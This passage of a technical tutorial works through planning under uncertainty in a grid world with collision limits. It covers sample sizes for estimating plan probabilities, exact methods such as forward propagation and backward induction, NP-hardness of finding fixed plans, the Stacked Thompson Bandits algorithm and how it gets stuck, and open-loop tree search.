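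| Horizon | Plans | Runs per plan | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,125 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 3,511 | 3.7 billion |
| 15 | 1.07 billion | 4,897 | 5.3 trillion |
| 20 | 1.10 trillion | 6,283 | 6.9 quadrillion |

Even then, the plan with the highest estimate may not be the best. Its estimate may be almost 0.05 too high while the best plan's estimate is almost 0.05 too low, so the chosen plan can be up to 0.1 worse. Halving that gap to 0.05 takes 14,042 runs per plan.

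When the estimates come from separate runs, the engineer can use the slightly sharper *Šidák correction*, which requires a confidence of (1 − α)^(1/N) on each plan. It would save 5 of the 3,511 runs. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* when they compare many randomly chosen policies. They prefer the union bound because it is easier to work with and the Šidák correction gains so little.

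The union bound also holds when the errors are related, so a program can save more computation by drawing ten random numbers for each round of runs and using them for every plan. Plans that begin with the same moves then go through the same states during those moves, which the program needs to simulate only once. One round over all the plans takes 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 simulated moves instead of 10,485,760, though the number still roughly quadruples with every extra step.

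### The exact probability of one plan

Each move of a plan either works or fails, so a ten-move plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of failure. A program could play out each pattern once and add up the probabilities of those that meet the requirement. This would give the exact probability in fewer runs than the 3,511 needed for an estimate, but a twenty-move plan has more than a million patterns.

*Forward propagation* avoids this growth by merging patterns that lead to the same state. Let Fₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s after t moves, with the collision count again part of the state. At the start, all the probability is on (0, 0) with no collisions. The plan's next action, aₜ₊₁, then spreads it over the following states:

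Fₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Fₜ(s) × P(s, aₜ₊₁, s′)

The program discards any probability that reaches a third collision. The total remaining after the tenth move is the satisfaction probability. There are 300 states, each with two possible successors, so checking a ten-move plan takes at most 6,000 updates. Starting from a corner, the agent cannot reach most cells in the early moves, which lowers the maximum to 1,320.

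The plan traced earlier (right, up, up, right, right, up, right, up, right, up) shows the merging at work. With p = 0.1, its first three moves have eight failure patterns but lead to only six states, all without a collision:

| Cell after three moves | Moves that failed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | none | 0.729 |
| (1, 0) | third, or second and third | 0.090 |
| (0, 2) | first | 0.081 |
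| (1, 1) | second | 0.081 |
| (0, 0) | first and third, or all three | 0.010 |
| (0, 1) | first and second | 0.009 |

After seven moves, the 128 patterns have merged into 30 states. Carrying the calculation to the end gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9415. Of the 0.0585 chance of a violation, 0.0531 comes from the case where the second move fails and the other moves up to the seventh work. The agent has then collided twice and is between two obstacles, and the eighth move hits one of them whether it works or not.

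A program can also use forward propagation on every plan. If it again reuses the work for plans that start with the same actions, it needs at most 839 million updates for all the ten-step plans, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### The best policy as an upper limit

A second exact method, *backward induction*, finds the best policy without listing any plans or policies. Let Wₜ(s) be the highest probability of staying within the collision limit from state s after t moves, if the agent can choose each later action in the light of its state. After the tenth move this is 1 for every state with at most two collisions. A state with three collisions always has the value 0. The program then works backwards through the steps:

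Wₜ(s) = maxₐ [(1 − p) × Wₜ₊₁(next(s, a)) + p × Wₜ₊₁(next(s, ā))]

Here next(s, a) is the state reached from s by moving in direction a, and ā is the opposite direction. Recording the best action in each state gives the policy, and W₀ at the starting state is its satisfaction probability. With 300 states, four actions, two outcomes and ten steps, the calculation takes 24,000 updates.

The general case takes more computation, because an action may lead to any state. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation as proportional to K|S|²|A| for K steps, |S| states and |A| actions, which is about 3.6 million for a dense model the size of the grid world. The policy also needs more storage than a plan. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), that storage grows with the number of states times the number of steps. The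 grid world's policy is a table of 3,000 actions, while a plan has ten.

No plan can have a higher satisfaction probability than the best policy, because a plan is a policy that ignores the state. The recurrence also shows this, working backward from the last move, after which the plan and the best policy have equal values in every state. At each earlier move, both average over the same outcomes for a given action, but the plan uses a prescribed action where the policy takes the maximum, so the plan's values are never higher than W. A planner can therefore use W₀ to decide when to stop searching. Once it finds a plan with a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of W₀, further search can gain at most 0.01.

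In the grid world a good plan is sometimes obvious, because the requirement only limits collisions and the agent doesn't have to reach a destination. Under the edge rule assumed earlier, an agent that chooses "down" ten times from the corner never leaves the leftmost column. A successful move takes it to a free cell it has already visited or leaves it against the edge, so only failed moves can cause collisions. On any map, this plan meets the requirement if at most two moves fail, which has a probability of 0.93 at p = 0.1. If the leftmost column has no obstacles, the plan always meets the requirement.

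Belzner and Gabor call the grid world "a very hard search problem" because each plan needs many runs, which is true for a planner that can only simulate. Anyone who knows the map and the failure rate can evaluate every plan exactly, and can find the best policy almost instantly. The ten-step problem therefore doesn't need simulation, but it is a useful test for a simulation-based planner because the right answer is available. Over longer horizons, exhaustive search becomes impractical even with exact evaluation. At a billion updates per second, the bound on its running time is about ten days for twenty steps and 29,000 years for thirty, whereas backward induction for thirty steps takes 72,000 updates.

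### When the states multiply

Backward induction takes little computation here because the grid world has few states. Suppose that five of the obstacles move independently, each taking one random step whenever the agent moves. Whether the next move is safe now depends on where they are, so the state has to include their positions. Each obstacle can be in any of up to 100 cells, so the five together multiply the number of states by up to 100⁵, or ten billion, from 300 to as many as three trillion. At eight bytes per state, a single table of values for three trillion states takes 24 terabytes.

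Researchers call this growth the *state-space explosion*. The number of updates also grows. If each of the five obstacles can move in four directions, they have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint moves, so each of the agent's actions has 2,048 outcomes instead of two. Backward induction over ten steps would then take up to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ updates.

Each simulated step takes only modestly more computation. The program draws one random number for the agent and one for each moving obstacle, six in total instead of one, and checks for collisions. Checking one plan with a margin of 0.05 still takes 738 runs, or about 44,000 random draws. The program needs to store only the current state of the current run. D'Argenio and colleagues stress this constant memory use as the distinguishing advantage of statistical model checking. Their method also produced useful results on problems too large for the corresponding exact engine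 in Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

However, counting states can exaggerate the cost of an exact method. If the five obstacles are interchangeable and never share a cell, they have 75,287,520 arrangements instead of ten billion. An exact method can also consider only the states that affect the answer. Bryce, Musliner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* for models in which actions also have deadlines. On one benchmark, their search graph had 37 nodes, while the existing method built 86,380 abstract states. Simulation makes most sense when the number of states can't be reduced in these ways, or when the engineer has a working simulator but no list of its probabilities.

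Simulation reduces the computation needed to evaluate each plan but not the number of plans. With moving obstacles, there are still 4¹⁰ ten-step plans, and a planner that samples only some of them may miss the best one. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that sampling policies has the same limit. It can establish that a result is achievable but cannot rule out a better one.

### Why the best plan can be harder to find than the best policy

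A policy has far more room for choice than a plan, so it may seem odd that the best one should be easier to find. The reason is that backward induction can settle each state separately. A plan has to use the same action in every state the agent might be in. At the last move, let Q(s, a) be the probability of success after action a in state s. The two methods then compare different quantities:

policy: Σₛ F₉(s) × maxₐ Q(s, a)

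plan: maxₐ Σₛ F₉(s) × Q(s, a)

The policy takes a maximum for each state and then averages, while the plan averages over the states first and then takes a single maximum. This links the plan's choices at earlier moves, because the best action now depends on what the plan will do later in all those states.

*Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) describes an exact method that finds the best plan by backward induction, treating each probability distribution over states, such as Fₜ, as a single state. However, each sequence of moves can produce a different distribution, so after t moves there may be 4ᵗ distributions, as many as there are partial plans.

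Complexity theory suggests that no method avoids this growth in every case. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether P equals NP remains open.

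When the input lists every state, finding the best finite-horizon policy is in P, as *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* sets out. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any fixed plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Forward propagation puts the problem in NP, since it checks a proposed plan in polynomial time. The proof of hardness translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a planning problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. In Lu and colleagues' version of the translation, which needs only two actions, a run works like this:

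1. On the first move, chance selects one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m.
2. The next n moves set the variables in order, one action meaning "true" and the other "false". The state records the selected clause and whether any value so far has made it true.
3. The run succeeds if the clause is true at the end.

A plan cannot respond to the selected clause, so it amounts to a single assignment. Leaving aside the discount that Lu and colleagues apply to rewards, its probability of success is the fraction of clauses that the assignment makes true. A plan that always succeeds exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A policy can depend on the selected clause, so it only has to give one of that clause's variables the right value. If the puzzle consists of the eight possible clauses over three variables, from "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" to "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃", every assignment makes exactly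 one of them false. The best plan then succeeds with probability 7/8, and the best policy with probability 1.

Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, link m² copies of such a problem in a chain, and a run must get through all of them to succeed. If the puzzle has a solution, repeating it succeeds every time. Otherwise no plan succeeds with a probability above (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is at most e⁻ᵐ. For the eight clauses this is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. An algorithm that always found a plan with even half the best possible probability could tell the two cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best plan's probability. The upper limit from backward induction can also be very loose, because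 the best policy succeeds every time even when the puzzle has no solution.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if the agent observes its state with probability one half at each step. In some runs the agent never observes anything, so a policy that succeeds every time must contain a fixed plan that works without observations.

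The policy's advantage depends on the input listing every state. With moving obstacles, an engineer would instead describe the rules for each obstacle, which is exponentially shorter than listing the states. For such compact descriptions, Littman and colleagues report that finding the best policy over a polynomial number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding a good fixed plan of limited length is no harder in this sense and may be easier, because it belongs to a class inside PSPACE. Even comparing one plan's exact probability with a threshold becomes at least as hard as any problem in NP. Simulation avoids this last difficulty by accepting a margin of error, because the hard cases are those with a probability extremely close to the threshold.

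Lu and colleagues also made a stronger claim about fixed plans, that the time to find the best one must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis, so the claim has lost its support. The NP-completeness results do not rely on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm does not directly yield a faster planner. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm, but Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* found that algorithm to be no better than exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

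These hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use specially built problems unlike that of a robot among scattered obstacles. Lusena and colleagues note that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many problems, though nobody can guarantee this for all of them. It is therefore reasonable to search only a small part of the space, since this may find a good plan. Belzner and Gabor's baseline does this by trying 1,000 random plans, about 0.1% of the total.

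## Stacked Thompson Bandits, a search with one bandit per step

Random search chooses each plan without using the results of earlier ones. Belzner and Gabor designed Stacked Thompson Bandits (STB) so that the outcome of each run influences the choice of the next plan. Their 2017 workshop paper does not represent the current state of planning, but it is a good introduction to this kind of planner because the whole algorithm fits in sixteen lines and its main weakness is easy to reproduce by hand.

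### The bandit problem

A *bandit* is a repeated choice among options, called *arms*, whose chances of success are unknown. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Here, each arm has its own fixed probability of success, and the player sees only the result of the arm just pulled. The player can exploit what they already know by pulling the arm with the best record, or explore by pulling another, which may sacrifice a success now but reveal a better arm.

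A player who always pulls the arm with the highest estimated success rate can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. Suppose the player starts with the worst arm and it succeeds twice. With a uniform prior, its estimated success rate is then 3/4, while the estimate for each untried arm is 1/2. Further pulls bring the first estimate down towards 0.7, which is still above 1/2, so the player never tries the other two arms unless the first has a run of early failures.

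### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a remedy in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. His method gives each arm the Beta posterior introduced earlier for a single plan, Beta(s + 1, f + 1) after s successes and f failures. In each round the player draws one random number from every arm's distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and adds the result to that arm's record. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets pulled again.

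In another example from Russo and colleagues, the first arm has 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, the second has 400 in 1,000, and the third has 2 in 5. A player who always chooses the arm with the best record pulls only the first. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the current probability that it is the best, so it pulls the first arm 82 percent of the time, the third 18 percent of the time, and the second practically never. The third arm has a lower average than the first, but after only five pulls it could still be the better one.

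The standard measure of performance is *regret*, the expected number of successes lost by not pulling the best arm every time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound for Thompson sampling with K arms and T pulls. The regret is at most proportional to

√(K T ln T)

Ignoring the constant factor, the regret bound for four arms and 10,000 pulls is about 607 successes, or 0.06 per pull. If every ten-move plan is an arm, K = 4¹⁰ and the bound is useless until about 17.5 million pulls, because before then it exceeds 1 per pull, the largest possible loss.

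Regret is also not quite the right measure for a planner, because it counts every pull, and a violation in a simulator harms nobody. Only the plan that the agent finally carries out matters. Ontañón (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*, calls the shortfall of that final choice *simple regret*, and cites a result that strategies that minimise total regret do worse on simple regret. Thompson sampling uses most of its later pulls on the arm that already looks best, while a planner might gain more from testing the close competitors.

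### The algorithm

STB avoids a bandit with a million arms by using ten bandits with four arms each, one bandit for every step of the plan. For each step i and action a it keeps two counts, s(a, i) for successes and f(a, i) for failures. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all the counts to zero.
2. Start an empty plan.
3. For the first step, draw a number from Beta(s + 1, f + 1) for each of the four actions, using that action's own counts. Add the action with the highest draw to the plan. Do the same for every later step.
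4. Simulate the whole plan once and test the run against the requirement.
5. If the run satisfies the requirement, add one to s for each of the ten step-action pairs in the plan. If it violates the requirement, add one to f for each of them instead.
6. Return to step 2, unless something has interrupted the search.

One iteration therefore takes forty random draws for the plan, one run of at most ten moves, and ten additions. The choice at one step does not depend on the actions already drawn for the earlier steps. The bandits influence each other only through the shared result. (The published pseudocode numbers the steps from 0 to the horizon, which read literally would make eleven bandits. The plans in the experiment have ten actions.)

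Belzner and Gabor leave the stopping rule to the user, who might set a time limit. They suggest that the planner then choose, at each step, the action with the highest value of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This value is the mean of the Beta distribution, the same expression that gave the average of a plan's Beta posterior earlier, although the paper calls it the mode, or most likely value. The mode is s/(s + f). The difference matters for actions with few runs. An action with one success in one run has a mode of 1 and a mean of 0.67, while an action with 90 successes in 100 runs has a mode of 0.9 and a mean of 0.89. The paper's formula therefore selects the well-tested action, but someone who followed the label and programmed the true mode would select the one with a single lucky run.

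### Three iterations by hand

The next table shows the first three iterations on the map used earlier, with obstacles at (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2). U, D, L and R stand for up, down, left and right. The random draws are made up for illustration, and the table includes them only for the first step.

| Iteration | Draws at step 1 (U, D, L, R) | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, 0.58, 0.12, **0.83** | R U U R R U R U R U | false |
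| 2 | 0.44, **0.91**, 0.67, 0.25 | D R L U U L D R U L | true |
| 3 | 0.52, **0.77**, 0.36, 0.18 | D U R U R R R U L L | false |

At the start every distribution is uniform, so the first plan is completely random. Here it is the plan traced earlier, with the same failed second move and the same violation. All ten actions in the plan receive a failure. In the second iteration every move works, and the agent wanders around the corner without hitting anything. In the third, every move works again, but the agent runs into (4, 2) once and (2, 3) twice.

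The effect on the first bandit can be calculated exactly. These are the probabilities of its choosing each action:

| | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before iteration 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Before iteration 2 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Before iteration 3 | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| Before iteration 4 | 0.319 | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.105 |

One failure cuts the chance of choosing "right" from 25 to 10 percent, and one success raises the chance of choosing "down" from 30 to 47 percent. After a success and a failure, "down" has a mean of 1/2, the same as the untried actions, but its distribution is narrower, so it produces the highest draw less often than they do.

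Much of this credit and blame is undeserved. In the second and third iterations, "down" at the first step left the agent where it was, at the edge of the grid, yet STB recorded a success for it and then a failure. In the first iteration, the run ended at the eighth move, so the simulator never carried out the ninth and tenth actions, but STB still recorded a failure for each. Failures of this last kind are only noise, because any other action in those two places would have received them too. Over many runs they favour no action, although they slow the search.

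If the search stopped after three iterations, the planner would return the second plan, except at the first, fourth and tenth steps, where there would be three-way ties. By then, that plan would have succeeded once.

### Forty pairs for a million plans

With ten steps and four actions, STB stores two counts for each of the 40 step-action pairs, or 80 in total. A single bandit over complete plans would need about 2.1 million. For twenty steps, STB stores 160 counts, compared with 2.2 trillion for the single bandit. STB's memory use also stays the same however long the search runs. *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (Phan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) kept this property in a later stack of bandits with horizons of a hundred steps and more.

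The small table also lets the planner learn about plans it has never tried. Each action at each step belongs to 4⁹ = 262,144 different plans, and its counts combine the results of all those that STB has simulated. After 1,000 iterations, a step-action pair has 250 results on average, whereas 1,000 different plans tracked separately would have one result each. Any given plan shares at least one action, at the same step, with about 94 percent of the million possible plans, so a single run changes the planner's scores for nearly all of them.

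In exchange, the table cannot record which actions work well together. Ontañón, who used a similar method to command armies in strategy games, where ten units with five possible actions each have about ten million joint moves, states the underlying assumption openly and calls it naïve. Applied to plans, it is that the value of a whole plan is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

μ(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀) ≈ m₁(a₁) + m₂(a₂) + … + m₁₀(a₁₀)

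If that were true, the best action at each step would not depend on the actions at other steps, and ten separate bandits could find the best plan. It is often false in the grid world, where the safety of "up" as the eighth move depends on where the first seven moves have taken the agent.

In Ontañón's own method, separate bandits rely on the assumption to propose new combinations, while an additional *global* bandit keeps a record for every complete combination tried so far and returns to the good ones. STB updates its counts after each result but keeps no record of which plan produced it.

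For the same reason, STB's update only looks like Bayesian inference. It treats one result for a ten-action plan as ten separate results, one for each action. After a failed run, a proper posterior would reflect that something about the combination went wrong, without counting a full failure against each action. Russo and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a driver gives a whole route a single good or bad rating and the planner has to learn about the individual roads. Exact updating is impractical there, so they use approximations that still treat the rating as evidence about the whole route.

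### The experiment

Belzner and Gabor tested STB in the random grid worlds described at the beginning. STB received only the true or false result of each run. To track its progress, they estimated a plan's true satisfaction probability from 1,000 separate runs. They plotted this estimate at each iteration for two plans, the one the bandits had just drawn and the one the planner would return if it stopped there.

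The drawn plan does worse for much of the search because it still includes exploratory actions. If each of the ten bandits picks its leading action 80 percent of the time, all ten do so together in only 11 percent of iterations. At 95 percent each, all ten do so in 60 percent of iterations.

In the example that Belzner and Gabor present as typical, both kinds of plan became more likely to satisfy the requirement as the search went on. They report that STB found "potentially close to optimal solutions" after trying a small fraction of the plans. Their benchmark for "optimal" was the best of 1,000 random plans, each estimated from 1,000 runs. Such a sample almost certainly includes a plan from the top 1 percent and has a 63 percent chance of including one from the top 0.1 percent, but its chance of including the single best plan is below one in a thousand. How far the best plan in the sample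 falls short of the true optimum depends on the map.

The baseline can also be too high, because the highest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate. If all 1,000 plans had a true probability of 0.9, the highest estimate would be about 0.93. Since the baseline can be too low or too high, a planner that reaches it may have found the best plan or may still be well short of it. For a grid this small, the exact methods of the previous section could have determined which.

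Trying only a small fraction of the plans is not impressive in itself, because the baseline also tried only 0.1 percent of them. The baseline did use a million runs, but many of them were on plans that a few violations would have ruled out. The paper doesn't include a fair comparison, which would give both methods the same number of runs and let random search drop bad plans early.

Belzner and Gabor also tracked the mean of the chosen actions' Beta distributions and the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. As they had expected, the means rose in the long run and the coefficient fell. This is weak evidence that the search works, because a planner that has settled on a mediocre plan shows the same pattern. The coefficient falls whenever results accumulate. At a mean of 0.8, it is about 15 percent when s + f + 2 is 10, and 1.6 percent when that sum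 is 1,000.

The published results are example runs at one grid size and one horizon. They do not include the number of worlds tested, the share of searches that ended near the baseline, or a breakdown by failure rate, although worlds with rates near one half are the hardest. They also don't show how the number of runs needed grows with the horizon. STB's memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its running time may not.

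In some problems the running time grows much faster. Russo and colleagues describe a chain of states where the agent starts in the middle and only one of the two ends, each N steps away, gives a reward. Thompson sampling with a fresh draw at every step needs at least 2ᴺ attempts, on average, to first reach the reward, because the agent keeps turning round. STB also starts with an independent random choice at each step. If only one of the 4¹⁰ plans could meet a requirement, STB would need on the order of a million runs to get its first success, and until then its counts would contain only failures. The collision limit is much easier to meet because many plans can satisfy it.

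### How the search gets stuck

Belzner and Gabor also show a run in which STB got stuck in what they describe as a *local optimum*, a poor plan that no change to a single action can improve even though a better plan exists. They remark that many random search methods share this problem. A two-step plan is enough to show its specific cause in STB.

Suppose an obstacle lies ahead and the agent can go left (L) or right (R) at each of two steps. Going left twice succeeds 95 percent of the time, and going right twice 80 percent. Changing sides halfway usually causes a collision, so the mixed plans succeed only 10 percent of the time.

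| | Second action L | Second action R |
|---|---|---|
| **First action L** | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **First action R** | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first bandit never sees this table. It sees only how often runs succeed after it picks L or R, and that depends on the second bandit. If the second bandit picks R with probability x, the first bandit's two actions succeed at these rates:

L: 0.95(1 − x) + 0.10x = 0.95 − 0.85x

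R: 0.10(1 − x) + 0.80x = 0.10 + 0.70x

| x | First action L | First action R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.355 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The lines cross at x = 0.85/1.55, or about 0.55. When the second bandit picks R more often than that, R is the better choice for the first bandit. The table is symmetric, so the same threshold applies to the second bandit. Each bandit's shift towards R makes R more attractive to the other.

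x starts at 0.5, which slightly favours L, but a single run can reverse this. If the first plan drawn is (R, R) and it succeeds, both bandits then pick R with probability 2/3. At that probability, R succeeds 57 percent of the time and L only 38 percent. This happens on the first run in 0.25 × 0.80 = 20 percent of searches. With so few results, the search can still return to L, but it is more likely to stay with R.

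After many more runs, the bandits are unlikely to switch back to L. If each still tries L in 2 percent of iterations, both try it together in only one iteration in 2,500. When only one tries L, the run usually fails and lowers L's score further. The bandits also never discard old results. Suppose L has 10 successes and 90 failures at the first step, and the second bandit then switches to L permanently. The first bandit would need to try L about 470 more times, at a success rate of 95 percent, before L's mean reached 0.8.

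Thompson sampling does not have this problem in an ordinary bandit. If the four complete plans were the arms, their success rates would be fixed at 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the method would find (L, L) in the long run. This guarantee requires fixed success rates, but in STB they change as the other bandits learn. *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason nobody had established whether such stacks converge, and introduces a successor that updates a bandit only once the earlier ones have settled.

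Choosing the final action separately at each step can produce a plan even worse than a local optimum. Suppose the first three runs are a success for (L, L), a success for (R, R) and a failure for (R, L), each the most likely result for its plan. At the first step, L has a mean of 2/3 and R has 1/2. At the second step, L has 1/2 and R has 2/3. The planner would then return (L, R), which it has never simulated and which succeeds 10 percent of the time. More runs normally correct this, but the example shows why the counts can't be used to certify the plan.

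Teams of players who share one payoff and learn independently can fall into the same trap. Game theorists call it *relative overgeneralisation*, because each player judges an action by its average payoff over whatever the partner happens to be doing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a game in which two players have three actions each and earn 10, 6 or 4 if they both choose the first, second or third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and get 0 if only one chooses the third. Against a partner who chooses at random, the three actions are worth −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average. Independent learners therefore settle on the third and earn 4 instead of 10.

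In that game the learners start on the wrong side of the threshold, while in the two-step example they cross it only with some bad luck. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another game where the learners start on the wrong side. The best action looks worse than the others unless the partner chooses it at least two fifths of the time, and a partner choosing at random among three actions chooses it only one third of the time. Such cases are easy to construct with longer plans, because a good plan may need many particular actions at once, and random choices at the other steps rarely include them all.

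Researchers who study learning in teams often respond by giving good outcomes more weight than bad ones, so that an action is judged by what it can achieve with a cooperative partner. Garrido-Merchán lists several such methods. They work in his game because a payoff of 10 can be distinguished from a payoff of 4. STB receives only true or false, so a success from (R, R) can't be distinguished from a success from (L, L). If the planner scored each action by the best of k runs, an action with success rate m would have an average score of 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. This score ranks actions in the same order as m, so the planner would still prefer the same actions.

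### Running several planners

Belzner and Gabor suggest, but did not test, running several STB planners side by side (an *ensemble*) to reduce the risk of getting stuck. If each planner independently finds a good plan with probability q, then k planners all fail to find one with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.5, five planners all fail 3 percent of the time. With q = 0.05, they all fail 77 percent of the time, and it takes 59 planners to bring that below 5 percent.

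An ensemble therefore helps when a planner gets stuck by chance, but it helps little when the problem itself misleads planners. In the two-step example the initial conditions slightly favour (L, L), so a handful of planners should include at least one that finds it. In Garrido-Merchán's game the initial conditions push every planner towards the same wrong answer, and restarting mostly repeats the mistake. Since Belzner and Gabor do not report how often STB got stuck, their results give no estimate of q for the grid world.

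The planners also have to share simulation time. Ten planners that split 10,000 runs get 1,000 each, so a search that would have succeeded with more runs may stop too early. Memory is hardly a concern, since ten planners for the ten-step problem store only 800 counts.

The planners must keep their counts separate until the end. If one planner has settled on (L, L) and another on (R, R), adding their counts would bring back the ambiguity each had resolved and could produce a mixed plan. The ensemble should instead collect one complete plan from each planner and compare the plans in new runs. This takes few runs when the plans differ as much as they do here. After 100 new runs of each plan, the gap of 0.15 between (L, L) and (R, R) is more than three times its standard error.

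## Search trees and other ways to choose action sequences

Stacked Thompson Bandits can get stuck because each of its bandits pools results from every combination of actions at the other steps. A search tree keeps separate statistics for each sequence of earlier actions. It has one bandit for the first step, four for the second (one after each possible first action), sixteen for the third and so on. For ten steps, the full tree has

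1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

bandits, compared with ten in the stack. Each of these points of choice is a *decision node*.

The tree is still open-loop because each node stands for a sequence of actions, not a state. After "right, up, up" on the earlier map, failures may have left the agent in any of six cells, and results from all six go into the same node. In *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms*, Lecarpentier, Infantes and colleagues (2018) call an action *node-wise* optimal if it is best on average over such a mixture of states. It may not be the best action in the agent's actual state.

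In the two-step example of going left (L) or right (R) around an obstacle, the tree has three bandits:

| Bandit | Success rate of L | Success rate of R |
|---|---|---|
| Second step, after L | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Second step, after R | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| First step, at the start of the search | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| First step, once the other two have settled | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The rates at the second step never change because no further choice follows, so each of the two bandits there can find its best action as an ordinary bandit would. In the stack, once the second bandit mostly chose R, almost every trial of L at the first step failed. In the tree, results obtained after R don't affect the choice made after L, so continued trials of L eventually show that (L, L) is the better plan.

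### Growing and storing the tree

A planner does not need to build the whole tree in advance. OLUCT, the method of Lecarpentier and colleagues, adds one node per run:

1. Start at the first decision node. Choose an action, simulate it and move to the node for the longer sequence. Repeat until the sequence has no node yet.
2. Add a node for that sequence.
3. Choose the remaining actions by a fixed rule, often at random, and simulate them up to the horizon. This part of the run is a *rollout*.
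4. Add the result to the statistics of every node along the way.

At each node, OLUCT picks the action with the highest value of

x̄ + 2C√(ln t / u)

where x̄ is the action's average result at that node, u is the number of times the search has tried it there, and t is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. With C = 0.7, the value in the paper's experiments, the bonus is 0.95 for an action tried 10 times in 100 visits and 0.16 for one tried 500 times in 1,000. Thompson sampling can do the same job.

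The table compares what each method stores for the ten-move grid world, with two counts per action.

| Method | Bandits | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 10 | 80 |
| Tree after 4,096 runs | up to 4,096 | up to 32,768 |
| Full tree | 349,525 | 2.8 million |

The tree also has fewer results for each action than the stack does. If 4,096 runs try all actions equally often, each action at each step of the stack has 1,024 results. In a tree, the sixth step has 1,024 nodes with four actions each, so each of those actions would have one result on average. A tree that grew evenly to 4,096 nodes would cover the first six steps and two thirds of the seventh. The last three actions would still come from the random rollout. This is a serious gap if the agent has to carry out all ten moves as planned. In practice, the search concentrates on promising branches and goes deeper there.

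### When tree search finds the best plan

The best-known tree search of this kind is UCT (*upper confidence bounds for trees*), published by Kocsis and Szepesvári in 2006. It uses the same bonus as OLUCT but keeps separate nodes for different states. Its inventors argued that UCT converges to the best choice, but Shah, Xie and Xu found in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) that their proof is incomplete. The proof relied on an independence condition that the results at a node do not meet, because those results depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search proceeds.

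Shah and colleagues repaired the argument with a larger bonus, proportional to t^(1/4)/√u instead of √(ln t / u). Ignoring constants, the bonus for an action tried u = 100 times in t = 10,000 visits is 1 under the new formula and 0.30 under the old one. With the larger bonus and the right constants, the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, apart from a remainder from errors in the values at the ends of the branches.

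*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes this result as covering MDPs with deterministic dynamics, with later work extending it to random ones. An open-loop tree fits the deterministic case better than it may seem. Adding "up" to a sequence always produces the same longer sequence, even though the move itself can fail. The randomness affects only the result of a complete plan, whose chance of success is fixed. The argument should therefore carry over to the grid world under these conditions:

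- The starting state and the simulator stay the same throughout the search.
- The tree grows to the full ten steps, so that no part of the final plan depends on the rollout rule.
- Every node keeps trying every action, with a large enough bonus.
- The number of runs can grow without limit.

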